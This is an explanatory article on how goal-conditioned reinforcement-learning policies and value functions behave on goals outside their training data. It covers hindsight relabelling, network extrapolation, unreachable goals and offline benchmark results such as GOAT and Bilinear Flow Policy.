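# How goal-conditioned policies and value functions behave on goals outside their training data

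## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and when is a goal outside its training data?

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that takes a goal and observations of its surroundings as input, and picks actions to reach that goal. The goal is usually a target state, such as a block at a certain spot on a table or a figure at a certain point in a maze, and may be given as an image of that state. The same agent should be able to pursue a different goal without retraining. Most research on these agents belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from the outcomes of its actions, and most of the experiments use simulated robots, mazes and grid worlds.

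Goal-conditioned agents are appealing partly because their training data need no labels. Any state in a recording of a robot moving about, for example, can serve as a goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of benchmark tasks for such agents, likens this training to the next-word prediction behind language models. But users will also ask for goals that are missing from the recordings, and how an agent copes with those depends a good deal on the sense in which they are missing.

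### States, goals and values

At each step, the world is in a state s. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′, by a fixed rule if the world is deterministic and partly by chance if it is stochastic. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The reward is sparse, meaning the agent receives 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every step before that, so the reward doesn't indicate whether the agent is getting closer. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1.

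A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), is a learned rule that picks an action from the current state s and a goal g (strictly, it gives each action a probability). A goal-conditioned value function, V(s,g), is a learned estimate of how soon or how likely the agent will reach g from s. Q(s,a,g) is the same estimate for a given first action a. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, define the true value as the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until arrival, and count a run that never arrives as zero. In a deterministic world, an agent on the shortest route always needs the same number of steps d, and the definition shrinks to

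V(s,g) = γ^d.

With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has value 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A goal the agent is already at has value 1, and an unreachable goal, one that no sequence of actions can reach from the current state, has value 0.

Learning the best attainable values therefore amounts to learning shortest-path distances, as *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) points out. These distances form a quasimetric. They obey the triangle inequality (the shortest path from s to g is never longer than a path through some w), but the distance from s to g may differ from the distance from g to s, as with a one-way door. In terms of values, the triangle inequality becomes V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) × V(w,g).

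This convention makes very distant goals hard to distinguish from unreachable ones. The longest mazes in OGBench take up to 3,000 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a goal that far away has a true value below one ten-trillionth. No network's output is precise enough to distinguish that from zero.

Some works define the reward differently. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. A goal d steps away then has the value −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which ranks goals in the same order. The minimum value is −1/(1 − γ), for a goal the agent never reaches. With the paper's discount of 0.98, this is −50.

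### Hindsight relabelling

With sparse rewards, an untrained agent learns very little because it hardly ever reaches its goal, and nearly every trajectory carries the same uninformative reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed training on a recorded trajectory as if a state it reached had been its goal. In their example, a hockey shot that misses the net on the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

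When an agent takes five steps, from s₀ to s₅, and never gets near its goal, hindsight relabelling pairs each recorded action with the states that came after it.

| Recorded action | Goals it can serve as an example for | Steps to each goal |
|---|---|---|
| a₀, taken in s₀ | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| a₁, taken in s₁ | s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| a₂, taken in s₂ | s₃, s₄, s₅ | 1, 2, 3 |
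| a₃, taken in s₃ | s₄, s₅ | 1, 2 |
| a₄, taken in s₄ | s₅ | 1 |

One failed episode therefore gives fifteen training examples. From the third row, the network can learn that taking a₂ in s₂ led to s₅ three steps later, so in a deterministic world Q(s₂,a₂,s₅) is at least γ³, and higher if a shorter route exists. The formula for permitted goals in *GCHR* (2025) also includes the agent's current state, which adds one trivial example per step.

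In practice the training procedure samples from the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four sampling rules on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The first used only the final state, here s₅. The second drew a few random later states from the same run, the third drew from the whole run, including earlier states, and the fourth drew from every state the agent had encountered so far in training. Drawing four or eight later states worked best. The benefit of relabelling is clearest in their toy problem, where the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits to match a random target pattern. The agent could handle at most 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Fifty bits have about 10^15 patterns, so nearly every target in that test was new to the agent.

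An offline dataset is a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no further interaction during training. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the standard sampler for such data as a mixture of the current state, later states from the same trajectory, and random states from anywhere in the dataset. The trajectory proves that the agent can reach a later state, but there is no such proof or known distance for a random state, so training has to work out its value. A network trained only on later states has no examples of failure, which is one cause of the errors that relabelling produces.

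### Three ways to learn from the relabelled data

Temporal-difference learning trains a value to agree with the estimated value of the next state. For a recorded step from s to s′, the target for Q(s,a,g) is γ if s′ is the goal, and otherwise γ times the network's current estimate at s′. With s₅ as the goal, the step out of s₄ gets the target γ. Once the network has learned that, the step out of s₃ gets γ², and so on back to s₀. Information moves back only one step per round, and each round inherits the errors of the round before. This is slow, but it allows stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories to connect a start and a goal that no single trajectory connects. If another trajectory also passes through s₃, the value of reaching s₅ moves back along that one too. To estimate the best attainable value at s′, the method takes a maximum over all actions, but the dataset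 contains only some of them. The network's values for the rest are guesses, and the maximum tends to select those that are too high. Offline training adds no new experience to correct them, so the result is overestimation, a learned value higher than the true value.

Weighted imitation copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those estimated to lead to the goal sooner. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, write the objective as a sum of w × log π(a|s,g) over the relabelled examples, where the weight w grows exponentially with the action's advantage. In the convention used here, the advantage of a step taken before reaching the goal is γV(s′,g) − V(s,g). If the values are exact, then from a state d steps from the goal, an action that brings the agent one step closer has an advantage of γ × γ^(d−1) − γ^d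 = 0. An action that takes it one step further away has an advantage of γ^(d+2) − γ^d, which is negative. So the policy mostly copies direct moves, whereas plain imitation copies direct moves and detours alike. Errors in the values do less damage here than in temporal-difference learning, because they can only misweight recorded actions.

Pessimistic offline training counters overestimation directly by lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the dataset. Yang and colleagues combine relabelling with one such method, conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the temporal-difference loss. The penalty lowers Q across the range of possible actions and raises it on the recorded ones, so the agent prefers actions that the data support. This is sensible for goals the data cover, but a goal outside the data may require the actions that the penalty discourages. In Yang and colleagues'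 experiments, the penalty hurt success on unseen goals.

### Planning by distance

A latent-distance planner chooses actions by searching with a world model, without a goal-conditioned policy or value function. An encoder turns each image into a vector (an embedding), and the world model predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) count the encoder as part of the world model in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for this research.) The planner encodes the current image and the goal image, proposes many action sequences, and runs the world model along each. It searches for the sequence that minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the predicted final embedding and z is the goal embedding. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), the planner tries 300 sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for 30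 rounds, planning 25 environment steps ahead. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) executes only the first action of the best sequence, then replans from the new image. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists several prominent systems of this type, including DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM, all of which score a plan by the plain difference between two embeddings. They use this difference where other agents use V(s,g). It may not track the number of steps to the goal, because these planners treat closeness between embeddings as progress without learning a distance in steps.

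### Four things that "unseen" can mean

An unseen (or out-of-distribution) goal is a goal, or a pairing of start and goal, that did not appear in training. The term covers situations that have little in common, though they can all occur in a single maze.

In this example, a central hall has open doorways to a west room, an east room and a north room. A one-way turnstile leads into the hall from a porch to the south. The offline dataset contains two kinds of walk. Some start on the porch, go through the turnstile, visit the west room and end in the hall. Others start in the hall and end in the east room. No walk enters the north room. The agent is now in the west room.

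An agent may be asked to go from the west room to the east room when both appear in the training data but never in the same trajectory. It then has to stitch a walk out of the west room to a walk into the east room. Park and colleagues built maze datasets for this problem, in which each trajectory covers at most four cells and the agent must join up to eight trajectories to finish a task. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) treats stitching as a form of combinatorial generalisation, because the agent must combine familiar parts in a new way. Chowdhury and colleagues show that if training draws goals only from a trajectory's own future, the loss never sets a target for a start and goal that share no trajectory. In a table of values, the entry for "west room to east room" would keep its initial value. A neural network will also produce a value for that pair,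 carried over from what it learned on other pairs.

The north room is a short walk away, but it lies in a region the data doesn't cover. Stitching cannot produce the last part of the route because no recorded trajectory enters the room. The agent has to extrapolate by assuming that walking works the same way there as everywhere else. Yang and colleagues test this with a point that moves on an open plane. The recorded trajectories and goals lie mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lie all around that circle and another of radius 20. Heading straight for the goal works in every case, so an agent can reach all the test goals if it has learned that rule, but not if it has learned only the recorded routes.

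The porch is a real state that the data cover thoroughly, but the agent cannot reach it from the hall side of the turnstile. It can easily walk from the porch to the west room, but it cannot walk back. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), which builds grid worlds with one-way tiles and sealed-off rooms, shows that such a goal has a value of zero under every policy. Irreversible actions can also make goals unreachable. In a small game from *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024), a figure that picks up a sword can never put it down, so it can no longer reach any state without the sword. This kind of unreachability depends on both the start and the goal, since an agent that starts on the porch is already at the goal.

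Finally, the goal might be an image that shows the agent embedded in the wall between two rooms. This is an impossible goal, meaning an unreachable goal that corresponds to no state of the environment, and its value is zero from every starting point. Zhao and colleagues give one example that looks absurd, a picture of the game with no figure in it, and one that looks ordinary, a figure surrounded by lava tiles in an arrangement the game never produces. Impossible goals can come from the agent as well as from a user, because some agents generate their own intermediate targets with a learned model, and such models sometimes produce states that don't exist.

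The east room and the north room test competence. A route exists to each, so the true value is above zero and the agent's success rate is a fair measure of its ability. No agent can reach the porch or the picture in the wall, so success rate can't distinguish a perfect agent from a broken one, since both score 0%. These goals test whether the agent can recognise failure in advance, which we can judge from its value estimate and from what it does in response, such as stopping, asking, or picking another target.

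A policy alone cannot signal that a goal is unreachable unless its designers add an action for giving up. The probabilities in π(a|s,g) add up to one whatever g is, so the policy produces a move towards the porch just as it does towards the east room. A latent-distance planner has the same limitation, because some action sequence always ranks best. Only a value function has an obvious way to represent an unreachable goal, which is to give it a value of zero. This is why Zhao and colleagues attach a separate evaluator to planning agents to reject infeasible targets. The evaluator can still accept unreachable goals or reject reachable ones. One that rejected every goal would be right about the porch and the wall but wrong about the north room, so a fair test has to include both reachable and unreachable goals. How often a goal appears in the data cannot replace the evaluator's estimate, because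 the porch appears often but is out of reach, while the north room never appears but is a short walk away.

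## What does a network output for a goal it was never trained on?

A neural network calculates V(s,g) from the numbers that describe state s and goal g, using weights learned from other state-goal pairs, so it returns a value for any goal in the right format. The value's accuracy depends on where the new goal lies relative to the training goals, and on how much of the true function's shape the designers built into the network.

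### Filling in a table of states and goals

Earlier systems had learned a separate value function for each goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained one network for all of them. They reasoned that two nearby goals should have similar values, just as two nearby states do. Their main design uses two smaller networks. One turns the state into a short vector φ(s), the other turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and the value is their dot product:

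V(s,g) = φ(s)·ψ(g)

The simplest case, where each vector is a single number, shows how this fills gaps. Suppose V(s₁,g₁) = 0.8, V(s₁,g₂) = 0.4 and V(s₂,g₁) = 0.6, and that s₂ and g₂ never appear together in training. From s₁, the goal g₂ has half the value of g₁. With one number per state and one per goal, that ratio has to be the same from every state, so the network outputs 0.3 for the missing pair. If a one-way door separates s₂ from g₂, the true value is 0 and the network is wrong. Longer vectors can fit more complicated patterns, but it takes more data to determine their entries.

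Schaul and colleagues often trained in two stages. They first factorised a table of known values into vectors, then trained φ and ψ to produce those vectors from descriptions of the states and goals. In a grid world with four rooms, three numbers per vector were enough to reconstruct the values recognisably. One number seemed to separate the corners from the interior, and the other two to encode the room. As the vectors got longer, the agent reached optimal behaviour early, while the error in the values was still falling, so an agent can evidently act well on fairly inaccurate values.

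In the maze described earlier, going from the west room to the east room is a missing entry in such a table, because the start and the goal each appear in other entries. A goal that is absent from training is a missing column, and ψ has to compute its vector from the goal's description alone. Schaul and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with lava by training on a random half of the possible goals, and the network's values were good enough to be useful on the other half. With a random split, most test goals are close to training goals. They made the task harder in the four-room world by training only on goals in three rooms and testing on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24% (± 8), on a scale where random movement scores 0% and optimal behaviour scores 100%.

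That is clearly better than chance, but the conditions were favourable. Training supplied the true values, which a real agent would have to estimate. The network had also been trained on the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals, and φ and ψ shared their first layers, so what it learned about those squares as states could help it represent them as goals. The north room in the maze is a harder case because its states never appear in training at all. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019), a later paper that Schaul co-wrote, described this kind of generalisation as relying on the network's "interpolation power".

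### Straight lines and constants

Two results from the following years describe what ordinary networks do when they can't interpolate between training examples. Both come from supervised learning, where a network learns to match given answers.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Such a network's output is made of straight pieces, so moving outwards from the origin, it must eventually become a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately beyond the training range. They trained networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond that range, with an R² above 0.99 every time. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope converges to a constant at a rate proportional to 1/t,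 where t is the distance from the origin.

A ReLU network therefore gets most curved functions wrong outside its data. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. It can get a linear function right, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When the researchers restricted some training inputs to positive values, or held one fixed, the errors outside the data grew much larger.

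Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs such as noisier photographs or sketches in place of photos. The constant was usually close to the single output that would give the lowest average loss on the training data. For a network trained on squared error, that is the average of the training targets.

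They traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these added up to roughly the best single answer to give for every input. Some unfamiliar inputs don't cause this drift, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to fool the network.

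The straight line and the constant need not conflict, because the experiments changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the numbers larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues changed what was in an image and assumed inputs of limited size in their mathematical analysis. By analogy, a network might produce something like the straight line for a goal given as coordinates far outside the training area, and something like the constant for a goal given as a strange image. This is a guess, because neither team tested goal-conditioned values, and Kang and colleagues left Q-learning and imitation to future work.

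A more recent experiment confirms that plain networks still struggle outside their training range, and shows that how much they struggle depends on the target function. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) trained a standard generative network on inputs between 20 and 29 and tested it between 29 and 35. Each input had two correct answers, and they measured error as a fraction of the gap between them. The average error over three target functions rose from 0.22 to 0.51. Nearly all of that rise came from one function, where the error went from 0.25 to 0.97, while it grew only slightly on the other two. They measured the size of the error but not its shape, so the result doesn't favour either pattern.

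### A worked example: thirty steps away

Suppose the true value is V = 0.9^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal, and training covers distances from 0 to 10 equally. For simplicity, the network receives d directly, whereas a real one would have to infer it from s and g. The table compares the true value with two idealised networks, one that continues along the tangent at d = 10 and one that has reverted fully to the training average.

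| Steps to the goal | True value | Straight line | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 | (within training range) |
| 15 | 0.206 | 0.165 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.122 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.042 | −0.39 | 0.62 |

At d = 10 the curve has a height of 0.349 and a slope of 0.349 × ln 0.9, or about −0.037 per step. Twenty more steps at that slope lower the value by 0.73, to −0.39, which is impossible because no goal can have a value below zero. The constant is 0.62, the average of 0.9^0 through 0.9^10. That is about fifteen times the true value at 30 steps, and it would be the right value for a goal between four and five steps away.

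The straight line still slopes the right way, so an agent that compares two actions would still prefer the one that brings it closer to the goal. But a program that uses the value to decide whether a goal is worth attempting would reject a goal that the agent can reach. With the constant, the program would accept the goal, but the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

The constant also depends on the mix of training examples. If half the training pairs were unreachable, with a target of 0, the average would fall from 0.62 to 0.31. Kang and colleagues used this dependence in an image-labelling task with ten classes, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. The average reward for choosing a label was −3.5. As the images got noisier, the predictions of a network trained to predict rewards drifted towards that average, so abstaining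 more often had the highest predicted reward and the network abstained more. A standard classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. A goal-conditioned value function might give similarly cautious estimates if its training average were close to zero, but the estimates of one trained mostly on goals that the agent soon reached would drift towards being too optimistic.

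### Why a policy can succeed where its value function fails

On an open plane, the best policy is to move towards the goal g. An agent at (0,0) should take the same step for a goal at (30,0) as for one at (10,0), so the correct output for the distant goal is one the policy network has already learned. The value function, however, has to output a value outside the range it was trained on.

The policy is also a simple function that takes the difference g − s, which is linear, and limits its length to one step. If the network learns the subtraction and a fixed operation limits the step, the result of Xu and colleagues suggests that the network can extrapolate correctly to any distance. Their condition on the data still applies, so if every training goal lay north-east of the agent, the network could fit the data perfectly and still go wrong on a goal to the south-west.

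Walls remove much of this advantage. In a maze, the first step on the path to a goal may lead away from it, so the correct action depends on the layout around s as well as on g − s. In an unseen region, the policy may therefore be as hard to extrapolate as the value.

### Building the shape into the network

One remedy is to build the nonlinear part of the function into the architecture, so that the network only has to learn something close to linear. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance to a point by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, then taking the minimum of these sums. A network built to take a minimum over neighbours only has to learn the addition, and it extrapolated well to graphs with new structures and edge lengths. A network that sums over neighbours also has to learn the minimum,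 and it did not extrapolate well. The training graphs still mattered, with larger errors after training on very sparse or very dense ones.

The same idea repairs the worked example. In one of their experiments, Schaul and colleagues replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two vectors:

V(s,g) = γ^‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖

"Universal Value Function Approximators" computes a goal's value as γ^d, where d is the distance between the state's vector and the goal's, so the output can't go below 0 or above 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal 30 steps away gets the correct value of 0.042 if its vector lies 30 units from the state's, and on an open plane a linear map from coordinates to vectors can achieve that. The paper adopted this form because temporal-difference learning was prone to instability when it also had to generalise over goals. In a two-room grid world, the agent's behaviour generalised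 well after training on about a quarter of the state–goal pairs, though it didn't become optimal. The formula can't represent a one-way door because the distance is the same in both directions. Quasimetric networks remove this restriction.

Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, built in a different kind of structure. They split the value of an action into

Q(s,a,g) = f(s,a)·φ(s,g)

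where φ is now a network that takes both the state and the goal. The vector f(s,a) describes what the action does, and φ(s,g) describes which way the agent needs to go. Q is high when the two agree. What an action does is the same for every goal, so f can carry over to a new one. If training has paired an action with one goal and a different action with another, the network can combine the pieces to score the first action for the second goal.

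In Schaul and colleagues' form, one vector depends only on the goal, so it stays the same wherever the agent is. If a wall means the agent should go left from one spot and right from another, the state–action vector has to account for that difference, and it has to do so for every goal at once. Hong and colleagues also tried other ways of grouping state, action and goal, and none worked as well as the one they proposed.

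A simulated robot arm was first trained on targets on one side of its workspace, or close to the centre, and then on the remaining targets. Hindsight relabelling was off during the initial training, because a stray movement into the held-out area would otherwise have become a training goal. The bilinear network learned the new targets faster than a standard one. When the task was sliding an object to targets on the left, it did so even though its success rate on the original targets was only 48%, against 81% for the standard network. These results come from further training on the new goals, so they don't show how often either network reached them before that training. Updating only φ, with f frozen, still worked better than the standard network but much less well than updating both, so f still depended partly on the goals in its training data.

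Designers can also add a causal graph, which records what influences what in the environment. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) has an agent learn such a graph from its own experience. In one of the paper's tasks, the hexagon is always pink and the box always blue during training, and the test swaps the colours. Every shape and colour is familiar, but a network that relied on colour to identify the shape would fail.

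### Bilinear Flow Policy

Jung and colleagues' Bilinear Flow Policy (October 2026) applies a similar factorisation to imitation. It learns from demonstrations and has no value function. Jung and colleagues did measure its success at the first attempt. When the policy receives an unseen goal, it retrieves a recorded example (the anchor) and describes the current situation as the anchor plus a difference (the residual). This step is called transduction.

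One of the simulated tasks is pushing an object to a target. The demonstrations have targets with an x-coordinate between 0 and 0.3 metres, and the test targets lie between −0.3 and 0. A target at −0.2 can be written as an anchor at 0.05 plus a residual of −0.25. The anchor is within the training range, and some pairs of demonstrations differ by the residual, such as those with targets at 0.28 and 0.03, so only the combination is new. The method's range is limited because no two training targets are more than 0.3 apart. A target at −0.5 would need a residual larger than any in the data. In all the simulated tasks, the test goals stay within this kind of limit.

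The policy then combines a vector for the anchor with a vector for the residual through dot products. Filling in an unseen combination of anchor and residual is much like completing the small table at the start of this section. Jung and colleagues use that connection to prove that the error on unseen goals is at most a constant times the training error, provided that the right actions have this product form and the training data cover enough combinations. The design makes those conditions more plausible but can't guarantee them.

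The "flow" in the name refers to how the policy turns random numbers into a sequence of actions in small steps. Different starting numbers can lead to different valid solutions. A network that predicts a single answer tends to average these solutions, which would cause a collision if one passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right.

Jung and colleagues compared it with a plain flow policy, which takes the goal as an ordinary input, and with bilinear transduction, an earlier method that uses anchors and residuals but predicts a single answer. The simulations cover five tasks (pushing, relocating a ball, rotating a pen, stacking and picking up cubes) in seven settings. The real robot had to place a mug on a plate and insert a pipette into a test tube. All the policies in the table used camera images, the robot's own position, and the goal's coordinates or orientation.

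| Method | Simulation, goals within the training range | Simulation, unseen goals | Real robot, unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow policy | 91% | 30% | 18% |
| Bilinear transduction | 96% | 58% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 79% | 50% |

Success rates varied widely around the 79% average. Success was 99% when relocating a ball from a fixed starting position, 54% when the starting position varied, and 48% when stacking cubes. The average rose to 96% when exact simulator states replaced images. The real-robot results come from a single training run per method, and failures on the mug task became more common as the plate moved further from the training area.

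On the real robot, the plain flow policy often failed to grasp the mug or the pipette, although both were in their usual places. Only the goal was new, and the right way to grasp doesn't depend on the goal. An unfamiliar goal can evidently disrupt parts of the behaviour that should stay the same.

Neither better vision nor a larger network explains the gain. Jung and colleagues found that using a frozen, pretrained vision network instead of training one from scratch raised Bilinear Flow Policy's success on unseen goals from 45% to 76%, but slightly lowered the plain policy's. A more powerful action network raised Bilinear Flow Policy's success from 59% to 69% and lowered the plain policy's from 30% to 20%.

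The method currently needs a compact goal, such as a position or an orientation, and extending it to goals given as images or words is future work. Subtracting two positions gives a meaningful residual, but subtracting two goal images is useful only if an encoder first turns them into vectors whose differences are meaningful. The encoder may also make errors on unfamiliar images.

Jung and colleagues also propose a signal for when the training data support extrapolation. Before the robot moves, they compare the residual for the new situation with 20,000 residuals from training and score how well the training set covers it. Prediction errors were larger in the fifth of cases with the lowest coverage than in the fifth with the highest. They checked this against expert recordings for unseen goals, not the robot's success, so it's less clear how well the score would predict a failed attempt.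 The score also measures how familiar the residual is, not whether the robot can reach the goal. A target inside a wall can have an ordinary residual, because subtracting coordinates doesn't account for walls.

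## How often do policies trained on fixed data reach unseen goals?

Policies trained on offline datasets reached between 22% and 71% of unseen goals on average, depending on the method, when Yang and colleagues compared eleven training methods on 26 simulated robot tasks. The same methods reached between 45% and 91% of goals in the regions that the data covered. The methods differ in how well they cope with new goals, but much of the gap between them on unseen goals exists because some learned the tasks better in the first place.

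### A point on a plane

Yang and colleagues began with the point task described earlier, where the recorded goals lie mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The point moves at most one unit per step in each dimension. They trained each method on ten clean expert trajectories, on ten noisy trajectories, and on fifty noisy ones.

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and keeps each trajectory's original goal. GCSL (goal-conditioned supervised learning) also copies all actions equally, but relabels the goals in hindsight. WGCSL adds weights to GCSL's imitation of actions. DDPG+HER applies temporal-difference learning to relabelled data and trains the policy to pick the action with the highest estimated value. CQL+HER adds conservative Q-learning's pessimistic penalty to DDPG+HER.

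Each cell below gives the success rate on the circle of radius 10, then on the circle of radius 20, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | 10 clean trajectories | 10 noisy trajectories | 50 noisy trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 67% / 45% | 29% / 6% | 57% / 10% |
| GCSL | 72% / 3% | 66% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| WGCSL | 82% / 40% | 94% / 53% | 96% / 81% |
| DDPG+HER | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 16% |
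| CQL+HER | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |

The training data covers half of the smaller circle, so a policy that never left the recorded region could still score about 50% there. With clean data, CQL+HER behaved much like such a policy, and its paths stayed in the upper half of the plane even when the goal was in the lower half. DDPG+HER overestimated the value of actions missing from the dataset, so it avoided the recorded actions and took odd paths. With only ten trajectories, those paths missed every goal. Behaviour cloning did well on clean data, but with noisy data it copied the noise, and its success on the larger circle fell from 45% to 6%.

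WGCSL did slightly better with ten noisy trajectories than with ten clean ones. Noise moves the point to more places and in more directions, and WGCSL's weights reduce the influence of the bad moves on the policy. This would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that a ReLU network extrapolates a linear rule correctly only if its training data cover every direction. The evidence is thin, though, because WGCSL's success rate on the larger circle varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 19 percentage points.

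Relabelling also lowered the success rate in one case. With clean data, GCSL reached 3% of goals on the larger circle, while behaviour cloning reached 45%. One possible reason is that relabelling adds many goals only a few steps away, from which the network learns little about reaching distant ones.

### The robot benchmark

The main benchmark uses a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. The arm moves its gripper to a target (Reach), pushes an object (Push), picks one up (Pick) or knocks one across a table (Slide). The hand brings its fingers to target positions (HandReach). An agent that had already learned these tasks online produced the data, with added noise and some random actions. The datasets range from 200 trajectories for Reach to 20,000 for Slide.

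The tasks fall into nine groups, each with one task inside the training region and one or more outside it. In one of the Push groups, for example, Yang and colleagues kept only trajectories in which the object stays on the right side of the table. They then tested the policy on pushing from right to right, right to left, left to right and left to left. Of the 17 tasks outside the training regions, nine change only the goal, four change only where the object starts, and four change both. All 17 count as unseen goals, although the four that change only the start have goals inside the training region, and only the pairing of start and goal is new.

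The table gives average success over the 9 seen and 17 unseen tasks. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Method | Type | Seen goals | Unseen goals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT(τ) | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3% | 67.9% | 75% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| IQL+HER | Weighted imitation | 89.3% | 60.0% | 67% |
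| MARWIL+HER | Weighted imitation | 88.5% | 53.1% | 60% |
| CQL+HER | Pessimistic | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| MSG+HER | Pessimistic | 68.5% | 43.1% | 63% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation, no relabelling | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| GCSL | Plain imitation | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| DDPG+HER | Temporal-difference learning | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53% |
| Behaviour cloning | Plain imitation, no relabelling | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

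GOAT is Yang and colleagues' method, built on WGCSL, and GOAT(τ) is a variant that uses a different loss to train the value function. IQL+HER learns its value function without estimating the value of any action outside the dataset, then trains the policy by weighted imitation. MSG+HER trains five value networks and lowers its value estimates for actions on which they disagree.

Weighted imitation methods take the top five places. GoFAR is also a weighted method, but it finishes below both pessimistic methods on unseen goals, despite easily beating them on seen goals. Yang and colleagues suspected that GoFAR's lack of relabelling caused this. When they added relabelling, its success on unseen goals rose by a large margin.

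### Some tasks carry over far better than others

The averages hide a wide spread. Here each cell gives success on seen goals, then the average over that group's unseen tasks.

| Task group | CQL+HER | WGCSL | GOAT(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, right to left | 100% / 95% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Reach, near to far | 100% / 88% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 91% |
| Pick, right and left | 92% / 84% | 94% / 89% | 97% / 89% |
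| Pick, low to high | 100% / 45% | 99% / 67% | 99% / 78% |
| Push, right and left | 83% / 41% | 93% / 60% | 96% / 77% |
| Push, near and far | 78% / 56% | 94% / 62% | 97% / 68% |
| Slide, right and left | 20% / 5% | 71% / 41% | 82% / 59% |
| Slide, near to far | 44% / 7% | 73% / 17% | 77% / 25% |
| HandReach, near to far | 2% / 0% | 70% / 32% | 73% / 33% |

Reach is similar to the point task. The gripper can travel straight to the target through open space, so the rule the policy learned on one side works on the other. In Slide, the arm has to hit the object so that it comes to rest on the target, which leaves little chance to correct a bad hit. A more distant target needs a harder hit than any that succeeded in the data. HandReach involves many joints at once, and five of the eleven methods scored close to zero on it even for seen goals.

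Tasks are usually harder when both the start and the goal are new than when only one is. In the left–right Push group, WGCSL succeeded 63% of the time when only the goal was new, 68% when only the start was new, and 48% when both were new.

### What GOAT adds

To see which parts of GOAT(τ) matter, Yang and colleagues started from behaviour cloning and added one part at a time:

- Hindsight relabelling raised success on unseen goals by 7.1 points.
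- Weighting actions by their advantage, the estimated gain from taking them, added 24.3.
- Data selection added 9.0. It keeps full weight for actions above a threshold and cuts the rest to a twentieth. In most tasks, the threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of actions keep full weight.
- Averaging five value networks added about 1.3.
- Uncertainty weights added 4.5. They give more weight to examples on which the five networks disagree, which tend to be rare in the data and to have distant goals.
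- Expectile regression added 3.0. This loss penalises errors in one direction more than the other, and in GOAT(τ) it penalises values that are too high.

Advantage weights improved the policy on both seen and unseen goals, raising success on seen goals from 62.3% to 88.5%. Adding four more parts raised success on seen goals by less than three points, to 91.2%, but on unseen goals by almost 18 points, so a researcher who tested only on seen goals would have had little reason to keep those parts.

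Another design choice also affected unseen goals more than seen ones. GOAT estimates advantages from Q(s,a,g), a function that takes an action as input. Replacing it with V(s,g) lowered success from 90.3% to 87.8% on seen goals and from 67.9% to 51.4% on unseen ones. When the goal was to lift an object higher than in the data, success fell from 72% to 18%.

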